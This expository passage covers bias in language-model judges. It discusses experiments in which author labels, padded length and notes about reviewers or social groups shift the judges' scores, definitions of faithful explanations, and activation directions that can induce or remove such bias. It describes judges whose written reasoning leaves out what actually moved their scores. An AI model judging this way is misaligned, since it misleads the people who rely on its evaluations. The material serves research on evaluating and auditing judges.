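The experiments used printed scores, so a label could have shifted the score distributions without changing any printed score. That shift could also change how tied candidates rank. A user who adopts the method should compute the mean of the score distribution for each criterion, which will break many of the ties, and then test whether labels affect those means.

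Tapwal and colleagues left the labels in the prompt while the judges wrote their notes. Locking the notes prevents the judge from revising its evidence later, but it may already have chosen lenient evidence for a favoured author. When a cue is easy to separate from the candidate, as an author's name usually is, the user can remove it before the judge reads anything.

Length and style are harder to remove, and the method may be more useful there. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts favouring it rose by at most 2 percentage points with fixed notes, by 4 to 11 with direct verdicts, and by 9 to 14 with the criteria listed. The printed prompt for the last method also asks for the verdict before the explanation, so its result doesn't show that reasoning first makes a judge easier to influence.

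Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels changed the explanations a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same. They represented each explanation as an embedding vector and found average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, these distances correspond to cosine similarities between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations about the same pair of summaries would normally have a positive similarity, so the result may contain an error.

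### What counts as a faithful explanation

Tapwal and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if learning it does not change the probability of the verdict, given the evidence:

Pr(verdict | evidence, explanation) = Pr(verdict | evidence)

Here the evidence means the relevant features of the source and the candidates. The definition is meant to rule out influences from outside the evidence, but it also rules out reasoning that works as it should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a judge's traces find a proof correct, the other 40% find an error in it, and the verdict always follows the trace. The probability of "yes" is 0.60 given only the proof, but 1 given the proof and a trace that finds it correct. The explanation fails the test because the verdict depends on it.

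A judge that writes the same paragraph about every candidate would pass, because the paragraph contains no information about the verdict. A judge that always produces the same output for the same input would also pass, as long as the irrelevant parts of the prompt never change. The evidence then determines both the verdict and the explanation, even if the explanation is misleading.

The experiments use a more practical standard, cue invariance, under which changing an irrelevant cue changes neither the verdict nor the measured properties of the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues call this necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. It is not sufficient because a judge could reward length, praise accuracy in its explanation, and still be unaffected by every author label.

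Cue invariance isn't necessary for faithfulness either. A judge that prefers an answer because an expert wrote it, and gives that as its reason, is biased but faithful. The 2026 paper by Marioriyad and colleagues allows for this by accepting a changed verdict if the judge attributes the change to the cue.

A more useful standard would have two parts. Changing a reason in the trace should change the score in the direction the reason implies, and the trace should mention anything in the prompt that changes the score when altered. Users can test the first part quite thoroughly for a given trace, but they can test the second only for cues they think of. For example, a judge's traces may reliably mention author labels but never mention bullet points, even though bullet points raise its scores.

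### Directions linked to bias inside the judge

A judge's activations may reveal influences that its written reasoning omits. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10. They then added notes or made small edits that did not change the factual content. Llama-3.1-8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84. Its average fell by 1.56 points when a note said that most earlier reviewers had disliked the answer, and by 0.94 when a note linked the author to a negatively perceived group. It rose by 0.77 when a note said that someone had carefully revised the answer. Oddly, a note saying that most reviewers had liked the answer also lowered the average, by 0.46.

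The researchers also asked people to compare answers with and without four kinds of cue, including reviewers' opinions and the author's social group. The average ratings were all within 0.04 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale, so people did not react to the cues as the judge did.

Reasoning before scoring did not remove the effect of unfavourable cues. With a strict grading prompt, the cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.35 points when it reasoned first and 0.36 when it did not. With a more lenient prompt, the drops were 0.855 and 0.745. The reasoning traces were written before the score, unlike the reasons in the label experiments, but these figures don't show whether the traces mentioned the cues.

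To find out how a cue acts inside a judge, Xu and colleagues looked for a direction in its activations:

1. Run the judge on an answer with and without the cue, and record the activation vector h just before the score.
2. Keep the pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction.
3. Summarise the differences between the two vectors as a single direction v, for example by taking the main axis along which they vary.
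4. Add a multiple of v to the activations for an answer without the cue, or subtract it when the cue is present, and let the model continue to its score.

The intervention in the last step is h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v is the direction, and α sets the strength. Because the intervention changes activations, which a probe only reads, it can show that a direction affects the score.

The researchers measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average number of points by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution of scores into the other. The table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's scores moved when the researchers added a direction to answers without any cue. The columns compare the cue's own direction with directions found for other cues and with random directions, all added at the same strength.

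| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author belongs to a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| The claims lack citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| No person has reviewed the answer | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The effect therefore can't come just from disturbing the activations. But the directions for other cues had about 40–45% as much effect as a cue's own direction, so the directions seem to share a component. That component may partly represent a low score rather than any bias, because the researchers chose pairs in which the score had fallen. It would be useful to compare these directions with ones found from answers that score lower because of real errors.

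On answers not used to find the direction, subtracting it closed 45–54% of the gap between the biased and original scores for the three cues tested. Having a language model rewrite the text to neutralise the cue closed only 9–15%.

This restores the overall distribution of scores better than it restores the ranking. The Wasserstein distance ignores which answer received which score, so it can be small even if many answers have changed places. In the main tests, the rank correlation between the corrected and original scores was 0.81 for missing citations, 0.67 for reviewers' opinions and 0.83 for unreviewed answers. These are higher than the 0.74, 0.56 and 0.77 from rewriting the text, but many answers would still be out of their original order.

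A simple classifier used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not trained on, while a language model that read only the text reached 0.63. A user with an open judge could use such a classifier to choose which scores to recheck with the cue removed.

The activation experiments show that a cue can influence a score through a measurable change inside the model. Because the judges gave their scores without writing any reasoning, the experiments don't show whether a trace would mention that influence. A researcher could test this by adding the direction before the judge starts its trace. If the judge then found new faults in an unchanged answer without mentioning any cue, the trace would contain invented reasons for a bias the researcher had introduced.

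### What an incomplete trace can still tell a user

A trace that omits an influence on the score may still contain useful evidence. If a trace includes the claim that a program fails on an empty input list, the user can run the program on one. This test shows whether the candidate has the fault, whether or not the fault determined the score. If the claim is false, the score deserves less trust.

Traces are also more likely to affect the score when the judge needs to write out the work. If a judge accepts wrong calculations when it scores directly but rejects them after working through the steps, the written steps are probably contributing to the verdict. The trace could still leave out other influences, such as a preference for the longer of two correct solutions.

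A trace that doesn't mention a cue is often very weak evidence that the cue had no effect on the score. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that an author label influenced a score, and the judge never mentions labels that didn't influence it. If the judge mentions influential labels only 1% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention the label lowers the chance from 30% to 29.8%. If the judge mentions them 57% of the time, the chance falls to about 16%. To calculate this, the user would have to measure how often the judge mentions labels that did influence it, which is different from an overall acknowledgement rate.

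If the trace mentions an irrelevant cue, the user should remove the cue and score the candidate again to see whether the score changes. The mention alone doesn't prove that the cue affected the score, as Qwen's remarks about ethnicity show.

The same approach works for reasons in the trace that concern the candidate itself. If the trace cites a missing example as the reason an essay lost points, the user can add a good example, change nothing else and score both versions over several new traces. A higher average would support the explanation, although the essay might also score higher because it is longer. Replacing the example with an equally long passage that contains no example would show how much of the gain came from length. Until the user has done this, it is safer to tell the author that the trace mentioned a missing example than that the missing example lowered the score.
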